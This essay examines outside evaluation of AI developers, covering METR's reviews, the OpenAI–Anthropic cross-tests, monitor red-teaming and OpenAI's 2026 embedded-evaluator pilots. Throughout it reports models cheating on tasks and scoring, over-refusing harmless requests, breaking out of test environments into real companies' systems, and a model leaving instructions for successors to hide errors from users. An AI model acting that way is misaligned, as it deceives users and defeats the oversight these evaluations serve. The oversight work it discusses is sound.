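Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release. It requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and contains significant redactions. The Trust can request a review in other cases, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it had not yet done so.

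There is a reasonable case for separating reviews from releases. Developers release models often, and METR took about a month to review the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and two months to review the next one. Waiting that long for every minor update would delay releases and add little safety. Evaluators could review the general argument in advance and spend a few days checking whether it still holds for a new model. A model much more capable than its predecessor would still need a full review before release.

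### How the NTSB keeps track of replies

Anthropic promises to let reviewers criticise its risk reports and its conduct during the review, but its rules for outside review do not require it to reply in public. American transport safety has a well-tested system for requiring replies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and sends recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and operators, but it cannot force anyone to follow them. Federal law does, however, require the Department of Transportation to say within 90 days whether it will carry out a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and to give reasons for any refusal.

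The Board assesses each reply and gives the recommendation a public status. These are some of the main ones:

| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Open – Acceptable Response | The recipient is making progress on what the Board asked for |
| Open – Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is moving too slowly, but the Board is still trying to persuade it |
| Closed – Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the Board asked |
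| Closed – Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient achieved the same aim in another way |
| Closed – Unacceptable Action | The recipient did not do what the Board asked, and the Board has stopped pursuing it |
| Closed – Reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the Board that the recommendation was mistaken or unnecessary |

The US National Transportation Safety Board reports that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations over the decades. This suggests that a critic without a veto can have considerable influence if everyone can see who has refused. It doesn't prove that the public record explains the adoption rate, because the Board also has expert staff, legal powers to collect evidence and the attention of Congress. Adoption can also take many years. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, the Board urged the FAA to reduce flammable vapour in aircraft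 tanks, but the FAA did not issue its final rule until 2008.

The share of recommendations an AI developer accepts would be easy to misread. If an evaluator made nine suggestions about wording and one to delay a release, the developer could ignore the only important one and still report 90% acceptance. Evaluators should therefore rank their recommendations by importance, as METR does by classifying issues as minor, significant or critical.

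METR's paired reviews already contain much of what would go in such a register. METR could have marked Anthropic's correction about training pressure as closed and its expected correction to the survey summary as open but acceptable. Objections with no public reply would have stayed visibly open until Anthropic answered them. Ninety days is too long for criticism of a model about to launch, so urgent findings would need a deadline before the release.

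The US National Transportation Safety Board gets its budget from Congress and can investigate a crash without an airline's invitation. An AI evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer, however, might mark a weak reply to its criticism as acceptable. Publishing the reply, with sensitive details removed, would let readers check whether the evaluator was too lenient, as well as how the developer acted.

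### When critics are wrong or disagree

Critics are sometimes wrong, so a developer should not have to act on every criticism. METR once objected that Anthropic could have checked whether Opus 4.6 wrote about its decisions to cheat on a set of impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR withdrew the objection. If METR had been able to require the check, Anthropic would have had to spend time producing evidence for a point that a short message could settle.

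A developer could also accept that a criticism is correct and reasonably leave its conclusion unchanged. METR thought that Opus 4 might manage hour-long software tasks if someone ran it in a very expensive way, for example by comparing 1,000 attempts. But METR said this would not be strong evidence of sabotage risk, partly because the method was so impractical.

Sometimes a proposed remedy would do more harm than the fault it is meant to fix. The NTSB has long wanted airlines to put children under two in their own safety seats instead of on a parent's lap. In 2005 the FAA refused to require this, arguing that the cost of an extra ticket would lead some families to drive, which is much more dangerous than flying. People can dispute the FAA's estimate of how many families would switch, but its reason was specific enough to test, unlike a general assurance that it takes safety seriously and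 has considered the recommendation.

A developer that rejects a criticism should publish what the critic found, which part it rejects and why, and what evidence would change its mind. If the reason depends on a trade secret, the developer can show the evidence to the critic and let the critic say publicly whether it resolves the criticism. A developer that accepts a risk because the remedy costs too much should say so, because denying the risk would mislead anyone who relies on the model.

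Two evaluators may also reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer will be tempted to cite the more favourable one. Often the results don't conflict. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time, an evaluator who tries it 100 times has about a 13% chance of never seeing it work, and that result would not disprove another evaluator's successful attack. The developer should publish both results, with the number of attempts, and ask one evaluator to repeat the other's test.

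Evaluators who have seen the same evidence may still weigh it differently. Suppose one puts the chance of a serious fault at 2% and another at 20%, and the developer believes that releasing a faulty model would do 20 times as much harm as the delay needed to find and fix the fault. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 5%, so the decision depends on which evaluator is right. If a faulty release would do 100 times as much harm, delay is worthwhile above 1%, and so on either estimate. The developer should say which estimate it used and how it compared the harms, because its own view of the harms may matter much more than the evaluators' disagreement.

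## Holding rival developers to the same test

An evaluator's report on one developer rarely shows whether its competitors are any safer. To find out, customers choosing between models need results they can compare, and so do regulators deciding which company to look at first.

### What makes results comparable

Results for two developers are comparable if the evaluators asked the same questions, had similar access, worked in the same period and followed the same reporting rules. When each developer negotiates its own contract, any of these can differ, and readers may mistake a difference between contracts for a difference between models.

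| What should match | How separate contracts can differ | What readers might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | One evaluator tests for deception, the other only for hacking skill | The second model is honest |
| Access | One evaluator gets a version without safeguards, the other only the public product | The second model lacks dangerous abilities |
| Period | One evaluator tests in February, the other tests a newer model in August | The second developer takes more risks |
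| Reporting rules | One evaluator may publish every fault, the other only those the developer clears | The second developer has fewer faults |

Suppose two models each misbehave once in every 1,000 responses. An evaluator who collects 500 responses from the first has a 39% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once, while one who collects 5,000 from the second has a more than 99% chance. The developer that allowed more testing will probably get the worse report, which gives its rivals a reason to allow less testing.

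### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, they covered the same six models but used different tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of Anthropic's tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included for comparison. OpenAI (2025) ran its own tests on the two Claude models and compared the results with those for its own four. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have blocked the other's test prompts. The companies exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August, to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

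In Anthropic's largest test, an agent built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another copy of Claude scored them. The scorer could not see which model it was judging unless the model identified itself. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with plainly harmful requests more readily than o3 or the Claude models, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. But o3 wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

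OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than its own o3 at following higher-ranking instructions when a user contradicted them, but more vulnerable than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and got more answers wrong. Someone checking a medical dose might prefer the refusals, while someone brainstorming might not, so a single ranking would hide the tradeoff between refusals and wrong answers.

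Both companies warned against precise comparisons, with good reason. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only harness built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the unfamiliar tool format in about 6% of all transcripts. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their own software, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

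The choice of questions caused a different problem. OpenAI's red-teamers had written their conflicting-instruction prompts by looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed the same prompts on Claude. Claude may have scored well partly because nobody had looked as hard for its weaknesses. Similarly, Anthropic had built some of its scenarios around Claude's known problems. Asking every model the same questions is therefore not always fair. An evaluator could put the same effort into breaking each model, and run each one in both a common harness and the harness its developer recommends.

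The exercise also did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August, after the tests but before the results came out. Readers were therefore seeing results for OpenAI models that the company had already begun to replace.

### Rivals as testers

Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude between the tests and their publication. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that on 1 August Anthropic announced it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

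OpenAI answered that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, it called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, reports that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba considered the cut-off unrelated to the joint exercise, and that Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the exercise, wanted to let OpenAI's safety researchers use Claude in the future.

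Anthropic's promise is hard to apply because safety testing and product research overlap. OpenAI had reportedly compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing, and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Learning how Claude handles a conversation about self-harm could make OpenAI's model both safer and a better product. Anthropic may have had a fair commercial complaint, but it was also deciding for itself which of a competitor's tests counted as safety work.

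A rival is still a valuable tester because its staff know how these models go wrong and think of different questions. OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic had tested for unusual behaviour such as whistleblowing, where a model reports its user's apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. A rival also has no obvious motive to flatter, which gives Anthropic's praise for o3 some credibility.

No developer would want a competitor to examine its unreleased models or training records, so a rival can test only part of what matters. Either side can end the arrangement if relations worsen. A small developer may have nothing to offer in exchange, and two companies that train their models in similar ways may miss the same problems. Bowman and colleagues expect cross-developer exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and skill with unfamiliar models.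 They suggest that developers publish their test materials for anyone to use. OpenAI would like more standardised testing software and thinks government institutes are well placed to help with it.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

A shared evaluator can examine several developers' internal models without revealing any developer's secrets to the others. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the assessments into public reports on the industry. METR carried out the first round in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the same period at all four companies, from 16 February to 16 March.

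Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR ran its own tests, which included eight open-ended challenges according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It also considered incidents that the companies had reported to it privately.

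METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies chose which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report about all four. It sent them a draft a week before planned publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.

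METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly resistant to shutdown.

METR evaluated the four companies in the same period, on the same topics and with similar access to models, which came closer to a comparable test than the 2025 exercise did. Yet METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. Its progress report describes the monitoring systems as "of variable quality" without naming the better or worse ones, so a customer could not learn from it which developer supervises its agents best.

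METR had good reason not to rank the companies this time, because it had better evidence about one of them. In March 2026 it had attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems in a separate red-team exercise that an Anthropic employee initiated, and it used some of the findings in the report. It had not yet done the same at the other three companies. In a ranking, Anthropic might have come last on monitoring because it had allowed the hardest test.

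However, combining the companies' results hides the differences between them. Suppose three developers' monitors each catch 95% of harmful actions and a fourth developer's catch 35%. The average is 80%, which makes the fourth look much better than it is and the others worse. METR could reduce this problem without revealing trade secrets. It could name the companies when describing what access each one gave, which questions each declined to answer and how much each redacted, and combine only the sensitive findings. Once it had attacked all the monitoring systems equally hard, it could also name the companies when reporting those results.

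The reporting rules were also looser in practice than they look. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so one company could have removed far more than another without readers noticing. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. Leaving out weak claims is good editing, but it's hard to be sure that METR would have left out the same claims about a company with which it did not need a good relationship.

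### Companies that stay out

METR let any company in the pilot withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore know which four companies finished the pilot, but not whether any others started it. xAI is not among the four, although it has given METR access and tokens for other work. It may have declined, left partway through or never been invited.

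A known refusal would be more informative, but how much more depends on why companies refuse. Suppose an evaluator publicly invites 100 developers, 30 of which have a serious fault that they know about, and half of the faulty ones join. If joining is easy and safe, 90% of the 70 sound developers also join. The refusers are then 15 faulty developers and 7 sound ones, so a developer that refuses has a 68% chance of being faulty. If the terms put trade secrets at risk and only 60% of the sound developers join, 28 of them refuse alongside the same 15 faulty ones. The chance that a refuser is faulty falls to 35%, only slightly above the 30% rate among all 100.

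Better protection for secrets would make refusals less common and more suspicious. To judge a refusal, readers would also need to know whom the evaluator had invited and on what terms. Letting companies leave METR's pilot without being named may have been necessary to persuade four competitors to try something new, and METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. In later rounds, METR could name every company that leaves and let each one give its reasons.

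Some absences have innocent explanations. A start-up, for example, may not have staff to spare for weeks of questions. According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups or smaller companies among its members, and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) is not a member either. A company's position can also change quickly. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's survey recorded no external testing by Meta, but within a few months Meta had let METR examine its internal models.

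### Risks of using the same evaluator

An evaluator that works for several developers learns secrets that each would like to know about the others, and it could reveal one by accident. Telling a developer that its monitoring is unusually slow reveals that its competitors' monitoring is generally faster, and a recommendation to try a particular method might have come from a rival's private documents.

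A cooling-off period bars someone who has worked inside one developer from working inside another for a set time. This reduces the risk from technical secrets passing between developers, because those secrets lose value as the field moves on. But it also limits how many assignments scarce specialists can complete. Suppose an organisation has 12 specialists and each assignment takes two months. If they move straight from one developer to the next, they can complete 72 assignments a year. With a four-month gap after each assignment, they can complete only 24, although they could spend the gaps testing public models.

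A less costly arrangement is for the evaluator to assign a separate team to each developer. The teams would use an agreed set of questions and pass only their answers to a small group that writes the comparison. Few people would then know more than one company's secrets, but those few would need particularly strict rules on later employment.

A shared evaluator can also make the same mistake when testing every developer's models. Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States, tests the hacking abilities of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In 2026 it ran some of these tests in an environment that should have been sealed but was connected to the internet, and models from all four developers broke into real organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular later confirmed that the breaches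 were all part of the same issue.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying the incident was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping test models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular has since cut the models it tests off from the internet, according to a person familiar with the matter. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was a separate incident, and Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026) does not attribute it to Irregular.

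Early reports treated the breaches as separate breakouts at different companies, so they looked like independent evidence that developers were losing control of their models. Constantin argues that a misconfigured test is mainly a problem of managing a supplier. That is a fair account of the containment failure, but the breaches still showed what the models could do to real systems.

Sharing one evaluator can make mistakes less likely, but a single mistake can then affect every developer. If four evaluators each have a 5% chance of setting up a test badly, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of them will, but almost no chance that all four will. With one shared evaluator, the chance of a mistake falls to 5%. That mistake may go unnoticed if it makes all the scores wrong without changing the ranking of the models. Having a second organisation repeat a sample of the tests would help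 catch such errors.

The companies also told the public about the same problem at different times. Irregular informed the developers in late July, but their announcements were spread over about seven weeks. Meta confirmed its incident on 6 August, saying that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026).

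Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had informed the companies but saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly because they did no harm. Google also said that Gemini had stopped each time it recognised that it was in a real system. Those may be reasons to consider the incidents less serious, but anyone comparing the developers in August would have thought Google had avoided the problem. A common reporting rule could have required all four developers to announce the incidents on the same day, or let Irregular announce them.

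### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree on how outsiders should test them also have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself, but they weigh the benefits of most other cooperation against the harm to competition. They would probably treat joint safety testing in this more lenient way, though a company's lawyers may still prefer to avoid the legal risk.

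Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers even from demonstrably beneficial cooperation. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, though a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the choice just as well. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers can collaborate on safety standards.

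An exchange of information between rival developers can be illegal even if it goes through an evaluator. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the US Justice Department has argued that sharing information can break the law even without an agreement on prices, and even if competitors see only aggregated data. The American Action Forum cites the department's recent settlement with Agri Stats, which collected data from meat processors. The department had alleged that the information Agri Stats circulated let producers raise prices and reduce output.

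Whether sharing information harms competition depends partly on what the information is about. Meat producers could use figures on one another's output to restrict supply, but it is hard to see how a developer could raise prices by learning how often jailbreaks work on a rival's model. Launch dates, planned spending and the abilities of future products are more dangerous to share. A shared evaluator may need some of this information to judge risk, as METR did when it asked about the pace of progress, but it can withhold it from the other developers.

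Developers can agree to take the same test without agreeing on what to do about the result. A second article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause in development may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers that share an evaluator but decide separately when to release their models give a regulator much less to object to.

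The US has little antitrust guidance on collaboration between competitors. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines and asked in February 2026 for comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which generally favours less regulation, asked them to create a clear safe harbour for work on AI safety and security, meaning cooperation that the agencies promise not to challenge. Companies can already ask the agencies about a particular plan, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months.

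The venture capital firm a16z (2026) also wants a safe harbour for AI evaluation, but one that excludes companies with market power in highly concentrated industries. This exclusion would suit the start-ups a16z invests in, and it is also a sensible precaution, since cooperation among dominant companies can do the most harm. But if the agencies put the leading AI developers in that category, the safe harbour would leave out the companies whose models most need comparing. The agencies could instead protect large developers on the condition that an independent evaluator holds the data and publishes the results.

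Sceptics think developers may use safety as cover for collusion. ProMarket warns that Project Glasswing, an alliance in which large companies share sensitive information to guard against dangers from AI, risks breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act. Large developers could also agree on tests too expensive for smaller competitors, or agree to stop inviting an evaluator who had criticised one of them. Antitrust law could help evaluators in the last case, since it can prohibit group boycotts.

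Developers have found ways to cooperate when their commercial interests coincide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. Just Security considers the response inadequate and partly blames antitrust fears. But the companies worked together despite this legal uncertainty, so it can't fully explain why they have done so little joint safety testing.

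### Keeping the questions secret

A fair comparison also requires that no developer has trained its model on the questions. Suppose one model can solve 50% of new problems and another can solve 60%. If the first model's training data contains the answers to 30 questions in a 100-question test, it will get those 30 right and half of the other 70, for a score of 65, five points above the stronger model. Its developer may not have cheated, because published questions spread across the internet and into developers' training data.

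Models can also find the answers during a test. CAISI searched the records of its own agent evaluations and found that some models had come across solutions and others had exploited the scoring system without doing the task properly.

Blind test data, which the developers have never seen, are the usual defence against training to the test. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that uses such data. NIST (2026) invites outside organisations to supply unpublished datasets, each with a task. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them all on the same data with the same measures of success. It will publish the scores on a leaderboard that names each model and shows the uncertainty in each result.

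This is much more openly comparative than METR's pilot, but so far it has little to do with safety. NIST began with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. NIST also cautions that a model's performance on these tasks may not carry over to new ones. Developers don't have to take part, so one that expects a poor score can stay away.

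Evaluators could use the same method for some safety tests. A biology group could give a neutral host a set of unpublished dangerous requests, and the host could measure how often each developer's model refuses them. The host would have to run the models itself or forbid the developers to keep the requests. Even then, a model could recognise that it was being tested and behave better than usual.

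If the questions are secret, outsiders can't point out that a request was harmless or that the scoring was wrong. The host could let a few independent specialists check the questions in advance. It could also replace some questions each year and publish the retired ones, except for any that would help someone do harm, so that developers and critics could check whether the earlier scores were fair.

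## Evaluators working inside the companies: the agreements of 2026

An evaluator who receives a finished model shortly before its release cannot see how it came to behave as it does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this matters. A model can do serious harm while the developer is still using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning the model. Finally, a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Apollo argued that tests of final versions could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It asked for "employee-equivalent access" inside the companies.

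### The promises of September

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators what Zvi Mowshowitz calls "employee-level access". Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Both companies also promised evaluators freedom over what they published, but reportedly sought more control in the October negotiations than those promises suggested.

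Ten days later OpenAI said it would let outsiders assess its models during training as well as before launch. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI had named no partner and set no terms of access.

The terms "employee-level" and "employee-like" are imprecise because employees of the same company can have very different permissions. A recruiter may not have access to training code, for example, or an engineer to customers' data. In October METR suggested a more useful comparison, with an employee who studies similar questions. Anyone who knows the company could check whether an evaluator's access meets that standard by listing what the company's own alignment researchers can open and crossing off what the evaluator can't. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for more, the access that highly privileged employees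 have.

### Anthropic, METR and Faculty

METR's team has had employee-like access at Anthropic since October, apart from listed exceptions such as model architectures. METR's November report contained findings that were almost certainly unwelcome to the company, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

Anthropic also has evaluators from Faculty, whose parent, Accenture, promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. The Forum's letter would rule out significant other business of this kind. A damaging report by Faculty could make businesses less willing to buy those tools, so Accenture could lose money even if Faculty kept Anthropic as a client.

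There is still a case for using Faculty, because evaluators are scarce and a large consulting group can supply staff that small non-profits lack. Faculty could run technical tests while an organisation without Accenture's commercial interests interpreted the results. Its reports should also say who paid for the work and how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic. Anthropic has reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators who are new to it, so a favourable Faculty report would be much better evidence if Anthropic had given up that right beforehand.

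### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro quotes the company as saying the four organisations would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. These could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use | Who receives the findings |
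|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, saved versions from training, training data, test results and monitoring systems | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that OpenAI may have missed | Saved versions from that run, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records | The public, under OpenAI's general promise that evaluators can publish |
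| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | The public, with an unredacted version for a board committee |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings for the public |

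Apollo Research is studying "subversion", which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as attempts by models to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. There is some evidence of this danger. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's own published finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

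Transluce is examining OpenAI's tests, so its work affects how much readers should trust safety claims about models that Transluce does not examine. If OpenAI's test for deception misses half of the deceptive models, every safety claim that relies on passing that test is weaker than it appears.

METR's pilot addresses a gap in the Hugging Face investigation, which did not examine how the agents' behaviour arose in training. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. Because OpenAI chose its largest run, it had little freedom to pick a particularly well-behaved one. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would be another attempt to defeat OpenAI's monitors.

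Apollo and Transluce each described the terms they had accepted. The table also includes details of Apollo's agreement from UA.News and Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). The Transluce column is based mainly on its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
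| Team | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has reviewed and approved |
| Resources from OpenAI | Tools, computing power and equipment | Computing power, devices and workspace, but no fee |
| Conversations with employees | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Requests for more access | OpenAI can refuse because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property | OpenAI decides, and Transluce publishes each request and the answer |
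| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Attestation | Apollo needs it to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the point independently | None among the announced terms |
| Unreleased models | Included in the assessment | Included, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

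Both evaluators can publicly explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce's promise to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers is especially useful, because readers will be able to see whether OpenAI refused something important, which they couldn't tell from a report of "limited access" alone.

### METR's proposal as a yardstick

In October 2026 METR published a proposal for assessing a developer's alignment, with the aim of establishing the worst that the developer's AI agents could plausibly do. Mother Jones reports that METR wanted evaluators who run their own experiments to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what "an employee studying similar questions" would have, ideally including training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that METR's pilot would be "less expansive" than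 this.

The missing tools limit which questions METR can answer. Suppose it reads the transcripts from OpenAI's largest run and finds that the model increasingly hid failed tests from its users. METR could compare saved versions to work out when the behavior began, and the monitoring records would show whether OpenAI had noticed. To find the cause, however, METR would want to retrain from an early version with different rewards and see whether the behavior still developed. That would require the training code, the simulated tasks and a lot of computing power.

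Without such an experiment, METR could still report a serious problem, but it would struggle to say whether OpenAI's next run was likely to have it too. A single run also can't establish the worst that any of OpenAI's agents might do, because another model may have been trained differently or used tools that this one didn't.

OpenAI has good reasons to be careful about code and infrastructure. A thief would value the training code highly, and someone with permission to start experiments could damage an expensive run by mistake. Having OpenAI's engineers run METR's experiments would reduce both risks, but OpenAI would know what METR was looking for and could decide which experiments to run first. A separate copy of the training system, with limits on computing power and a record of every operation, would protect OpenAI while letting METR choose its own experiments.

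### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed in public about what the pilot covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions during the discussions.

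According to Infobae, Chen said that the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts, its monitors and company staff, and that Apollo could request more. The run used reinforcement learning, so despite its size it is only one part of one model's training. Meinke and Chen may therefore have been describing the same access, but they disagree about whether it is the start of Apollo's assessment or all of it.

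The answer matters because OpenAI asked Apollo to assess four separate claims, and one run is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

- The first claim is that training did not give models an incentive for subversion. Apollo could test this for the run it sees. It would learn little about other models, or about earlier stages of the same model's training.
- The second is that strong tests and red-teaming do not produce subversion. If Apollo can run demanding tests on saved versions from the run, it can assess this reasonably well for that model.
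- The third is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Training transcripts can't show what a model did later, when employees gave it real work, so Apollo would need records of that work too.
- The fourth is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Apollo could examine this in one model, but another might put less of its reasoning into words.

The third claim would be difficult to confirm even with excellent access. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and found no attempt at subversion, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 records contained one. If OpenAI had a million such records, nearly 1,000 could still contain attempts. Apollo could search more efficiently by using OpenAI's monitors to select suspicious records, but this would not find attempts that the monitors had missed. To find those, Apollo would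 need its own search methods and enough access to use them on all the records.

Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, wrote in a memo that Apollo's access was less than OpenAI's announcement had promised and "insufficient to assess the claims". Infobae reports that Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to say it could not reach a conclusion. This seems right for the first and third claims if Meinke has described the scope correctly. The prediction could be wrong if OpenAI later adds other models and records of internal use.

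Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. A published list of Apollo's requests, like the one Transluce has promised, would settle much of the argument without revealing what was in the records.

Chen's complaint about publicity has some merit, because developers will hesitate to admit evaluators who turn every unfinished negotiation into a public quarrel. But OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain its conditions and limitations, and a complaint about scope is more useful in the first month of a pilot than in the final report, when it would be too late to examine anything else.

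An inconclusive report would still have some value. Apollo has said its reports will include the questions it couldn't assess, so careful readers would not mistake a lack of findings for good news. The greater danger is that OpenAI or a journalist could later cite the pilot as evidence that outsiders checked all four claims.

### What critics and OpenAI say about the pilots

Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and compared their position to that of an "employee" who can discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

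Not having access to Slack restricts evaluators more than it may seem. Staff often mention an odd result to one another long before anyone writes a formal document about it, and evaluators can't request a document they don't know exists. Giving them every conversation would be excessive, since some concern employees' private affairs or unrelated projects. OpenAI could instead let evaluators search the channels used by the teams under assessment. Staff who knew about this might move their franker remarks elsewhere, so evaluators would still need private interviews.

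Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, Tomek Korbak wrote on X that the programme contradicted Altman's pledge and treated auditors like contractors hired for particular tasks. Korbak was the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, so he knows unusually well what an evaluator at OpenAI needs. He also has a grievance, because OpenAI dismissed him in October. Readers can easily compare his criticism with the published terms, though, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

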